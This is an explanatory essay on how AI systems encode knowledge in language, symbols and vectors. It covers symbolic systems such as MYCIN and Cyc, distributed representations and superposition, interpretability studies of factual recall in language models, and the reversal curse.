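# Language, Symbols and Vectors as Ways to Encode an Artificial Mind's Knowledge

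## What does it mean to encode knowledge in language, in symbols or in vectors?

Knowledge representation is the study of how a machine can hold information about the world in a form it can use. Artificial intelligence researchers have worked on this problem since the 1950s. In early programs, people wrote facts and rules by hand in a formal notation. A neural network holds what it has learned in a very large collection of numbers, which are set during training. Language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, hold their knowledge this way too, but they read and write ordinary sentences and often work through hard problems in text before answering. One system can therefore use several formats at once, some of which people can read far more easily than others.

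A representation is a state inside a system that stands for something and that the system uses as a stand-in for it. *What Is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993) calls it a surrogate. A program that plans the assembly of a bicycle has no wheels or chains inside it, so it reasons about internal stand-ins instead of handling the real parts. What a representation stands for limits the form it can take. A graph, meaning dots joined by lines, may contain loops, but a graph that represents a family cannot. If the lines stand for parenthood, a loop would make someone their own ancestor.

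### The formats

Philosophers distinguish what a representation is about from the physical state that carries it. In *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*, Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani call these the content and the vehicle. They compare the difference between formats inside a mind or machine to the difference between a photograph and a written description.

A linguistic representation holds knowledge or reasoning as sentences in a natural language such as English. A symbolic representation holds it as discrete symbols combined by explicit rules, as in logic or a computer program. A sub-symbolic, or distributed, representation spreads knowledge over many numbers, and an individual number need not mean anything by itself. The numbers are usually arranged in vectors, which are ordered lists.

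Another format is analog representation, in which some quantity or arrangement in the vehicle varies with the thing it represents, as the height of the liquid in a thermometer varies with temperature. Maley (2026) argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that all representations that mirror the structure of their object are analog, which would include maps. A map that shows Dallas inside the outline of Texas also shows roughly how far Dallas is from the border, even though nobody wrote that distance down.

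### One piece of knowledge, encoded three ways

Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. We can work out the capital of the state containing Dallas from these two facts together, but not from either one alone.

In English, the encoding is the two sentences themselves. Anyone can write, check or correct them. They can be short because the reader already knows a great deal, for instance that "Dallas" here means the city and not the television series.

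In symbols, the same facts might read `located_in(dallas, texas)` and `capital_of(texas, austin)`. A program can combine them using the rule that if X is located in S, and C is the capital of S, then C is the capital of the state containing X. It puts `dallas` in place of X, finds `texas` for S, and arrives at `austin` purely by matching symbols. If a programmer replaced `texas` with `s17` everywhere, the program would run exactly as before, but a human reader could no longer tell from the name that the symbol refers to Texas.

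For vectors, a toy example is enough. Let (0.6, 0.8) stand for Dallas, (0.8, −0.6) for Oakland, (1, 0) for Texas and (0, 1) for California. This grid of four numbers holds the location of both cities:

```
0.6   0.8
0.8  −0.6
```

We look up Dallas by multiplying each row by the Dallas vector, entry by entry, and adding up the products in that row. The first row gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the second gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The result is (1, 0), the vector for Texas. The same procedure takes Oakland to (0, 1), the vector for California. A second grid could take Texas to a vector for Austin.

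The fact about Dallas is spread across several numbers in the grid, not stored in any single one. Changing the 0.6 in the top left corner to 0 makes both lookups wrong. Dallas then yields (0.64, 0) and Oakland yields (−0.48, 1). Real networks use vectors with thousands of entries and put further operations between the grids. They also represent more properties than a vector has entries, which researchers call superposition.

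### What a system knows and how it stores it

All three encodings hold the same knowledge. The usual way to make that precise comes from *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. At the knowledge level, an observer describes a system by its knowledge and goals, and predicts that it will choose actions that lead to those goals, given what it knows. This description leaves out how the system holds its knowledge. Encoding belongs one level down, at what Newell called the symbol level, along with the data structures and the processes that work on them.

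At the knowledge level, saying that a system knows the two Texas facts means saying that it knows everything that follows from them, including the answer about Dallas. Newell accepted that no real system draws every consequence of what it knows, and he described the knowledge level as an approximation, often a poor one. When a system has both facts but fails to connect them, the explanation lies at the symbol level. Newell summarized the relation as "Representation = Knowledge + Access". He pointed out that access requires computation, so the same knowledge can be easy to access in one encoding and infeasible to access in another.

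His example was a chessboard with two opposite corners missing, to be covered with dominoes that are each two squares long. A program that represents the task as all the ways of laying dominoes has to search an enormous number of arrangements, while one that represents it as a count of black and white squares finishes almost at once. Opposite corners share a colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so no covering exists.

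The name "symbol level" can mislead, because Newell counted pictures, remembered scenes and written texts among the structures that can carry knowledge, and he did not privilege logic. But he described the level in terms of symbolic expressions, so applying his distinction to vectors stretches it somewhat. This seems fair, because one can still ask what a network knows separately from how its numbers encode it.

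Newell also kept English off the list of practical storage formats because in 1980 nobody could write down the procedures that get knowledge out of an English sentence, whereas in logic both the formulas and the rules of inference were explicit. Language models now have procedures for English that work very well, but no one wrote those either. They formed in training, as numbers, so a person can read a sentence in a language model's notes but can't read the process that uses it.

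### Five roles for a representation

Davis and colleagues argued that people disagree about representations partly because a representation has five roles, which place competing demands on it.

1. It is a surrogate for things in the world. Every surrogate leaves something out, so a system that reasons widely enough about the natural world will reach false conclusions sooner or later, even if its logic is flawless.
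2. It is a set of ontological commitments, meaning a decision about the terms in which to view the world. The relation `located_in` assumes that a city lies inside one state, and it has no natural place for an urban area that straddles a state line, as Texarkana does.
3. It is a partial theory of intelligent reasoning, because it settles which inferences a system may draw and which it ought to try first.
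4. It is a medium for efficient computation.
5. It is a medium of human expression, in which people tell the machine things and tell one another.

The second role can change a whole system. MYCIN and INTERNIST were both medical diagnosis programs, but MYCIN's designers framed medicine as rules that link symptoms to diseases, while INTERNIST's designers framed it as a collection of typical cases to match against the patient.

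The article deals mainly with logic, rules and similar notations, which people already write and read, so these fill the fifth role almost automatically. Vectors suit the fourth role very well on modern hardware, but a trained network does not automatically fill the fifth, because people don't tell each other facts as lists of several thousand numbers. English fills the fifth role well but is much less convenient for a machine that has to derive exact consequences.

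### How a language model turns text into vectors and back

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses the Texas facts as its opening example. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and other characters that it treats as single units. It then looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At each position, every layer computes a contribution from the current vector and adds it to that vector, so the vector works like a running total.

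Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between positions, so information computed at "Dallas" can reach the final word "is". The other component, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

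This computation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the numbers the layers use to multiply and transform the vectors. Training sets them through many small adjustments that make the model better at predicting text, and they then stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the vectors the model computes while it processes a particular input. In the toy example, the grid represents the weights, and the result (1, 0) is an activation.

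### Weights, activations and text

Format therefore matters in three places. A model's weights hold its lasting knowledge, and its activations hold its thinking at any one step. The third place is the text it writes or consults, which may be its working on a problem, its notes from earlier sessions, or documents found by a search.

Engineers who build agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, now classify memory in a similar way. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes parametric memory in the weights, latent memory in the model's internal states, and token-level memory in explicit units that one can access and change individually. Token-level memory includes both structured records and sentences, so it covers both symbols and language.

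The choice of encoding affects how much control users have over what a system remembers about them. *MAPLE* (2026) proposes a memory design for agents and gives the example of Sarah, a user who prefers code examples to prose explanations. If the system stores her preference as a line of text, Sarah can see, correct or delete it. If it stores the preference in a small set of additional weights, it may adapt to her more smoothly, but she can no longer see what it has stored about her. Latent memory is efficient, partly because the system doesn't have to reread a long history as text (*Toward Efficient Agents*, 2026), but it usually disappears when the session ends. Most working systems combine these forms.

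A designer has the most control over the text. They decide whether the model writes out its working before it answers, whether it consults a database, and whether that database holds English or formal records. For the network itself, the designer chooses the number of layers, the length of the vectors, the training data and the training goal. Choosing to build a neural network already means that the knowledge inside it will take the form of numbers.

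Training determines the rest: what a given vector stands for, which weights hold the fact about Dallas, and how the model reaches an answer. Anthropic's researchers found, for instance, that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one of which estimates the sum while the other works out the last digit exactly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that people do not program such strategies into the model directly. Training also influences the text, since a designer can require the model to write out its working without controlling what it writes.

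### Reading, tracing and editing

"Inspecting" what a system knows can mean three things. Reading content means finding out what a state of the system represents. Tracing a computation means following the steps from an input to an answer. Editing a representation with a predicted effect means predicting how changing a state will change the system's behaviour, making the change, and checking that the behaviour changes as predicted.

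The small symbolic program allows all of these without special tools. Its owner can open the file and read `located_in(dallas, texas)`, and can check a log to see which facts the rule used. If the owner changes `texas` to `california` in that line, the program must answer `sacramento`, provided the file also lists California's capital. English notes in a language model's memory are just as easy to read and change, but the effect of a change is less certain because the owner can't tell from the note alone what the network will do with it.

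A network's computation is easy to trace in one sense, because a computer can record every multiplication. But that record is like the sums in the toy example without the information that (1, 0) stands for Texas. It is useful only if someone can also work out what the numbers represent.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports all three kinds of inspection on the Dallas prompt. Individual neurons tend to take part in many unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a more readable approximation of the model. The approximation has 30 million features, which are directions or simple shapes in activation space that each correspond to a recognisable property. To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the passages of text on which it was most active. Some features concerned Texas, and others pushed the model towards naming a capital city.

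They then traced how the features influenced one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with the "capital" features to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also had a direct link to "Austin". For the edit, the researchers went back to the original model, suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". Activating features for Georgia instead produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople".

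The edits are stronger evidence than the trace because they changed the model itself, while the trace describes the approximation. The edits also led to specific new answers, whereas mere damage would more likely have led to nonsense. Still, the paper presents selected successes. The researchers gained satisfying insight from its method on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic estimates that analysing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of work.

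The swap also lasted for only one run. It changed the activations but not the weights, so the same prompt, run again without the swap, would still end in "Austin". A permanent correction has to change the weights, where adjusting one fact can affect others, just as changing a single number in the toy grid affected both Dallas and Oakland.

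## How does a system reason with explicit symbols, and what can be read from it?

A symbolic system reasons by matching patterns of symbols against rules and building new patterns from the matches. Much early AI research was based on the assumption that this is enough for intelligence. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon stated this assumption as a scientific hypothesis.

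### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In this account, symbols are physical patterns, such as states of a computer's memory, that a system joins into larger structures called expressions. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also designate a process. If the system can carry out that process, it can interpret the expression, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

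The physical symbol system hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that people could organize any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence.

Newell and Simon treated the physical symbol system hypothesis as a generalization from evidence that could prove false, and compared it to the germ theory of disease. They argued that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence by pointing to programs that played chess, solved puzzles and scheduled resources. They argued that symbol systems are necessary by pointing to computer models of human problem solving, and to the lack of any rival theory specific enough to test in the same way. Neural networks are now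 such a rival, and they work, so the argument from the lack of rivals no longer holds. The hypothesis could still be true if analysis showed that these networks carry symbol structures in their vectors.

### Deriving the capital, step by step

Here are the Dallas facts in first-order logic, a notation with variables and with symbols for "all" and "some":

```
F1   located_in(dallas, texas)
F2   capital_of(texas, austin)
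R1   ∀x ∀s ∀c ( located_in(x, s) ∧ capital_of(s, c)
                → state_capital_for(x, c) )
```

The sign ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". A program that has to find the state capital for Dallas can start from the question and work back to the facts, a strategy called backward chaining:

```
Goal  state_capital_for(dallas, c), for some c
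1     R1 concludes this if x = dallas
      New goals: located_in(dallas, s) and capital_of(s, c)
2     F1 matches the goal located_in(dallas, s) if s = texas
      Remaining goal: capital_of(texas, c)
3     F2 matches the remaining goal if c = austin
4     Conclusion: state_capital_for(dallas, austin)
```

If F1, F2 and R1 are true, the conclusion must be true. R1 also applies to any other city in the file, and the program can use the same three lines to answer questions their author may not have had in mind. For example, given the query `state_capital_for(x, austin)`, it finds `dallas`.

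### The same knowledge as a production rule and as a network

A production rule pairs a condition with an action:

```
IF    the task is to find the state capital for X
AND   X is located in S
AND   C is the capital of S
THEN  report C and mark the task as done
```

The program keeps a list of current facts and tasks. It looks for rules whose conditions match the list, picks one, carries out its action and repeats. This format makes it easy to state what to do and when, and a specialist can write such a rule without studying logic. But the rule above works in only one direction. Someone has to write another rule to find the cities that go with Austin. *Major Lessons from This Work*, by the designers of the medical program MYCIN, says that a rule defines a fact in the context of its use, while logic tries to define it independently of any use.

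A semantic network stores the facts as labelled arrows between nodes:

```
Dallas --located in--> Texas --has capital--> Austin
```

To answer the question, the program follows two arrows. Everything the system stores about Texas is one step from the Texas node, and an arrow from Texas to "US state" lets Texas inherit whatever is true of states in general, such as having a governor. "Not", "or" and "every" are harder to represent, because a plain arrow only joins one thing to another. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". All Swedes have the same king but not the same mother. Logic expresses this difference through the order of "there exists" and "for each", but a simple network would use the same arrow for both sentences.

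### MYCIN

MYCIN, which a team at Stanford began in 1972, tested the limits of production rules. It advised physicians on antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism. It had about 450 rules and a list of 120 organisms. A typical rule stated that certain findings were evidence for a certain organism and gave a number for the strength of that evidence. MYCIN chained backwards from possible conclusions to findings, and prompted the physician for any finding it needed but couldn't derive.

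When MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. A second WHY moved one step up the chain and showed the goal that rule served. HOW showed the rules behind a conclusion. Suppose the Dallas program lacked F1 and asked the user which state Dallas is in. WHY would display R1. Once the program reached its conclusion, HOW would display R1 and the two facts. These explanations came from the rules the program was actually using, so no separate account of its reasoning was necessary.

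Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. The program, seven Stanford physicians and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

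| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings out of 80 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 62.5% |
| Treatment actually given | 46 | 57.5% |
| Average of five faculty specialists | 44.4 | 55.5% |
| Resident | 36 | 45% |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% |

MYCIN led the best-rated specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the study is stronger evidence that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. The sample was also small, at ten cases, and the evaluators often disagreed. The test started from written summaries, so a physician had already examined each patient and decided what was worth recording.

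MYCIN was never used on hospital wards. Its designers planned a trial there but didn't run it, and they retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978. They attributed that decision to what they had learned about introducing such a program into clinical practice, not to the quality of its advice.

### Cyc

Cyc was a far larger attempt, and it aimed at common sense instead of one medical specialty. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984. Lenat (1995) gave examples of the common sense he wanted a machine to have: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias leave such things out because their authors assume readers already know them.

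Cyc's staff wrote its assertions by hand. Lenat and Marcus report that four decades and 2,000 person-years of work produced tens of millions of them. They illustrate Cyc's reasoning with the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The description doesn't settle this, so the program needs background assumptions, including that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that the accomplishments of people you love make you happy, and that happy people smile. The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with the other statements until it reaches a contradiction, so it concludes that the person is smiling. The chain of steps serves as the explanation.

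Cyc's makers say it often produces arguments a hundred steps long within seconds. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, it searched for causal chains that could link a patient's genetic mutation to their disease. These chains also yielded predictions, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level, that one could check against patient records. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a possible insider-dealing case that Cyc found from an old organizational chart. Two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit together know each other.

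These reports come from people who built or sold Cyc, and there are no public benchmark results to check them against. Liu, in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, puts its cost at 200 million dollars and finds no evidence of general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm, possibly because the system is closed. Wolfram (2023) called Cyc "a magnificent experiment" in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, but he never managed to use it himself. The examples make it plausible that Cyc reasons well where its rules apply, but they don't show that enough rules would produce common sense.

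### Where hand-written knowledge breaks down

Getting knowledge out of people's heads and into a system is called the knowledge-acquisition problem. Cyc's staff looked for missing knowledge by reading ordinary text. When a sentence says that a horse went into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that the head is the horse's, so someone has to enter that horses have heads and barns don't. Someone also has to enter that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. Good generalizations save much of this work. One rule about how biologists classify species replaced roughly a hundred million separate statements like "no moose is a mouse". Adding staff didn't solve the problem, because larger teams generally got less done in total.

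Rules also tend to be brittle, meaning that they fail abruptly outside the cases their author had in mind. Add two true facts to the Dallas file:

```
F3   located_in(dallas, usa)
F4   capital_of(usa, washington)
```

R1 now also gives Washington as the state capital for Dallas. Its author assumed that `s` would be a state but never wrote that down. Adding one condition fixes this, but somebody has to notice the error first. MYCIN had similar limits. The instructions in the *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* assume that the patient may have an infection, and the program could only choose among the organisms on its list.

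Exceptions are also hard to handle in standard logic, because a new fact can never cancel an old conclusion. Lenat and Marcus give the everyday example of Fred, a Spaniard, who presumably speaks Spanish at home. If we learn that he lives in Vitoria, and the system contains the assertion that most people there speak mainly Basque, Basque becomes the better guess. Cyc therefore treats nearly all its assertions as true by default, collects arguments for and against each answer, and gives priority to the more specific argument. This means its arguments are no longer proofs. If each step in an argument is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the probability that a hundred steps all hold is only about 37%.

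Reasoning about change leads to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Suppose Texas moves its capital to Houston. One rule can state that the capital is Houston after the move, but that rule doesn't imply that Dallas is still in Texas, so a programmer has to state that too. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, the programmer might need up to 100,000 statements about what each action doesn't change. The usual remedy is a general default that things stay as they are unless an action changes them, and logicians have found compact ways to write it. The program must still work out indirect effects, such as whether the governor's office also moves.

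Search takes a lot of computation even when the system has all the knowledge it needs. If ten rules apply at every step, there are a million possible paths of six steps. Newell and Simon saw this growth in possible paths as the central threat to symbolic reasoning, and they thought of intelligence largely as the ability to avoid it. They noted that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, because they recognize so many patterns on the board.

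Cyc's developers ran into the same explosion. Their general theorem prover, which could in principle apply to any question, timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and they eventually switched it off. Cyc relies instead on over 1,100 specialized reasoners. One of them stores all chains of "is located in" ahead of time, so Cyc can look up in a single step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc is fast when a specialized reasoner fits the question, but otherwise it may fail to find an answer even when it holds all the knowledge needed.

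### Reading, editing and tracing the symbols

Readability is the main strength of symbolic systems, and Cyc can even translate its assertions into passable English. But a reader can learn only what the author wrote down. *Major Lessons from This Work* notes that MYCIN used the same form of rule for definitions, causes, statistical correlations and chance associations, so the program could not tell them apart. A rule might forbid tetracycline for young children without mentioning that the drug stains developing teeth, and asking WHY repeatedly would not reveal that reason. A rule may also do less than its name suggests, as in R1, where `state_capital_for` returned Washington.

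A single line is easy to edit. MYCIN's designers meant each rule to be a separate piece of knowledge that an expert could change without reprogramming the system. Foreseeing everything else a change will affect is much harder. Lenat and Marcus estimate that one step of reasoning from all of Cyc's assertions could yield tens of billions of new conclusions. Cyc's editing tools catch some mistakes by warning staff when a new assertion seems to contradict an old one. Deleting a false line may change nothing if other lines lead to the same conclusion.

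Cyc's traces list every step of an argument and the origin of every fact and rule in it. The Dallas trace is only a few lines long, so a reader can easily see why the answer is Austin. In a trace of a hundred steps, a reader may be able to confirm each step and still not see which ones mattered. A proof checker would not help with this, because it only verifies the steps. Someone could shorten the trace, but the reader would then have to trust that person's choice of what to leave out.

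It is harder to explain why a system did not reach a conclusion than why it did. A successful argument is one path through the search, but to show that no path worked, the trace has to cover all of them. Each line of the trace is readable, but a failed search can produce far too many. If ten rules apply at every step, a six-step success takes six lines to record, while a failed search to the same depth takes about a million.

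## How does a neural network store and recall what it knows?

A symbolic program stores the fact that Dallas is in Texas on one line of a file, whereas a neural network stores it in weights that also hold a great many other facts. The network has to compute "Texas" again every time a prompt requires it.

### Distributed representation

A neuron in an artificial network is a unit that holds one number while the network processes an input. The simplest way to store knowledge would be to give every city, person or idea its own neuron. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) discusses a version of this idea from neuroscience, a cell that fires only for one's grandmother.

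In a 1986 chapter, Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart described distributed representations, an alternative to giving each thing its own neuron. Each thing corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Ten neurons that are either on or off can represent ten things with one neuron per thing, but 1,024 with one pattern per thing, though only one at a time.

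Patterns can also be more or less alike, so what a network learns about one thing carries over to others in proportion to their similarity (graded generalization). Suppose training gives Fort Worth the vector (0.8, 0.6), close to the Dallas vector (0.6, 0.8), because the two cities turn up in similar sentences. Nobody put Fort Worth into the toy grid from the first section, but multiplying the grid by Fort Worth's vector gives (0.96, 0.28), which is much closer to Texas (1, 0) than to California (0, 1). The symbolic program would have no answer for Fort Worth. But if Tulsa, which is in Oklahoma, also had a vector near that of Dallas, the grid would wrongly put it in Texas.

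### Features as directions

Most research on what a network's activation patterns mean fits the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, every concept has its own vector, and a network's activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" is [2.6, 1.5].

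Context changes which features add up to a word's vector. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how the vector for "bat" might start with features for both sport and animals, then lose the animal features once attention brings in "baseball" from earlier in the text.

Linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of a network's activations, provide some evidence for the hypothesis. They often work well, but Davies and Khakzar point out that a flexible enough probe can learn the property even if the network doesn't represent it. Interventions provide more convincing evidence. Researchers found a vector for the Golden Gate Bridge in one language model, and when they strengthened it, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

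Addition ignores order, so a plain sum can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", a difficulty that the next section takes up.

### Superposition

Vectors with 4,096 entries can point in at most 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another. Superposition allows more directions by using ones that are only nearly at right angles.

We can measure how much two vectors interfere by their overlap, which we get by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. The overlap is 1 between a vector of length 1 and itself, and 0 between two vectors at right angles. If two random vectors of length 1 have d entries each, a typical entry has a size of about 1/√d, so each product has a size of about 1/d and is as likely to be negative as positive. The products mostly cancel, and their sum typically has a size of about √d × 1/d, or 1/√d. With d = 4,096, that is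 about 1/64, or 0.016.

Such near-misses are plentiful. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into d dimensions grows exponentially with d, as Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*

The interference grows as more features are active at once. Suppose 50 random features are active at equal strength, and we check whether a given feature is among them by computing its overlap with their sum. If the feature is absent, its overlaps with the 50 active features are each about 0.016 in size and have random signs, so they add up to about √50 × 0.016, or 0.11. The overlap with the sum is therefore near 1 for a feature that is present and near 0 for one that is absent, with an error of about 0.11 in both cases. If we count everything above 0.5 as present, we wrongly count only about three in a million absent features. With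 1,000 features active, the error rises to about 0.49, and we wrongly count roughly 16% of the absent features.

Superposition therefore depends on sparsity: only a few of all the features are active at once. Text meets this condition fairly well, since a sentence about Dallas is unrelated to most of the topics a model has learned. But superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. Tools such as sparse autoencoders, which a later section covers, are designed to separate the features again.

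### Features that form circles

Some features need more than one direction. If a model placed the days of the week along a line, Monday and Sunday would be at opposite ends, although they are neighbours. On a circle, each day is about 51 degrees (360/7) from the next, and adding days means rotating. Starting at Friday and rotating by three days ends at Monday.

In a 2025 paper, Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent days and months in circles of this kind. Their interventions indicated that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic. The findings revise the linear hypothesis without discarding it. A circle lies in a flat plane inside the larger space, so a network can still add it to other features, but one number along one direction cannot describe it.

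### How a model recalls a fact

Features describe what an activation contains at one moment. To recall a fact, the weights have to add information that the activation didn't already contain. An MLP layer can do this by multiplying the incoming vector by one grid of weights, setting weak results to roughly zero, and multiplying what is left by a second grid. The first grid can respond to one feature, and the second can then add others. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates this with the token "Jordan". Once a "Michael Jordan" feature is active there, weights leading out of it add facts the model has learned about him. The example is idealized, because superposition spreads this work over many neurons.

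In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the wider sequence of steps by which two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, recall a fact. They used about 1,200 prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model had to complete correctly with "Apple".

First, the model collects attributes of the subject at the subject's last token. Attention can only draw on the current and earlier tokens, so "Music" is the first position where the model can combine both words of the name. Early MLP layers then add related information to the vector there. To see what the vector contained, the researchers converted it into words as if it had come from the final layer. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top fifty words also appeared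 in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

Next, information about the relation, here "is owned by", moves to the final position. Attention in the upper layers then brings the matching attribute there from the subject. When the researchers blocked attention from the final position to the subject in these layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words had the most effect in earlier layers, where the probability fell by 35% to 45%.

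The last step is selective. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, the answer ranked first when the output of at least one attention layer was converted into words. In the subject's own vector, it ranked only about 1,000th on average. In roughly a third of these cases, the researchers also found an attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, whose weights contained the link between subject and answer. So even in these older models, the MLP layers were not the only store of facts.

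### What later work revised

That outline came from GPT-type models, and other models rely on their layers differently to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in the Qwen family, early attention layers contribute more to recall than early MLP layers.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked more closely at how attributes are added to the subject's vector. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, including "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the subject's vector, in this case the one for "Angela Merkel", after a given layer and passed it unchanged to all later layers. On average, the vector was ready after about five of Llama's 32 layers and eight of Qwen's 36.

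To find out which earlier layers mattered, the researchers replaced the input to some of them with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the real input to those layers. Llama needed about six steps on average and Qwen about eight, counting the initial token vectors as one step. A third of the Llama paths and over three quarters of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer. For more than 80% of the facts in both models, the researchers also found a second set of layers, usually deeper and longer, that could produce the same answer. It is unclear whether the models normally use these backups or whether they are left over from training.

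The 2023 sequence largely holds, since the needed information still accumulates in the subject's vector in the early to middle layers. But these results rule out the idea that each fact is stored in one particular layer.

Recall is more complicated for facts that change over time, because the model has to select among several objects that were each correct at some point. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) found two routes by which the year in the prompt affects the answer in four models with public weights. The year can adjust the subject's vector before the readout, or the final position can pick up the year directly and its MLP layers can make the answer that fits that year more likely. Both routes operate in most queries, and their effects add up.

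### Two facts in a row: Dallas, Texas, Austin

To answer the Dallas prompt, the model must first recall Texas, which the prompt never mentions, and then recall its capital. As described in the first section, Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorized the whole sentence, there would have been no intermediate representation of Texas to replace.

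*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes suppressing each group of features separately. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The model therefore computes the state and the request for a capital largely separately, then combines them. When the replacement was not a US state, the researchers sometimes had to intervene more strongly, so the second step may work better for some inputs than others.

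The paper does not explain why, during recall, attention connects the position of the Texas features to that of the final word. Its method can trace information between these positions, but it takes the attention patterns unchanged from the original model.

### The reversal curse

A lookup that starts from the subject works in only one direction. If a neuron responds to Dallas and adds Texas, a vector for Texas won't trigger that neuron. The toy grid also returns Dallas when given Texas, but only because its numbers are symmetrical about the diagonal, which ordinary training doesn't require.

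In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 further training on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 paraphrases of each. They then asked the model about each fact in both orders, from name to description and from description to name.

| Order in training | Correct in the same order | Correct in reverse |
|---|---|---|
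| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the order was reversed, the model gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It correctly named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. This second result is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

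The failure concerns facts in the weights. If the sentence is in the prompt, the same models can reverse it without difficulty.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) counts only cases where the original fact supports the reversed question, because a model shouldn't be expected to know the reverse of every sentence. From "Austin is the capital of Texas", a model can work out both which state Austin is the capital of and which city is the capital of Texas. But "Dallas is in Texas" doesn't determine which city to name when asked for a city in Texas.

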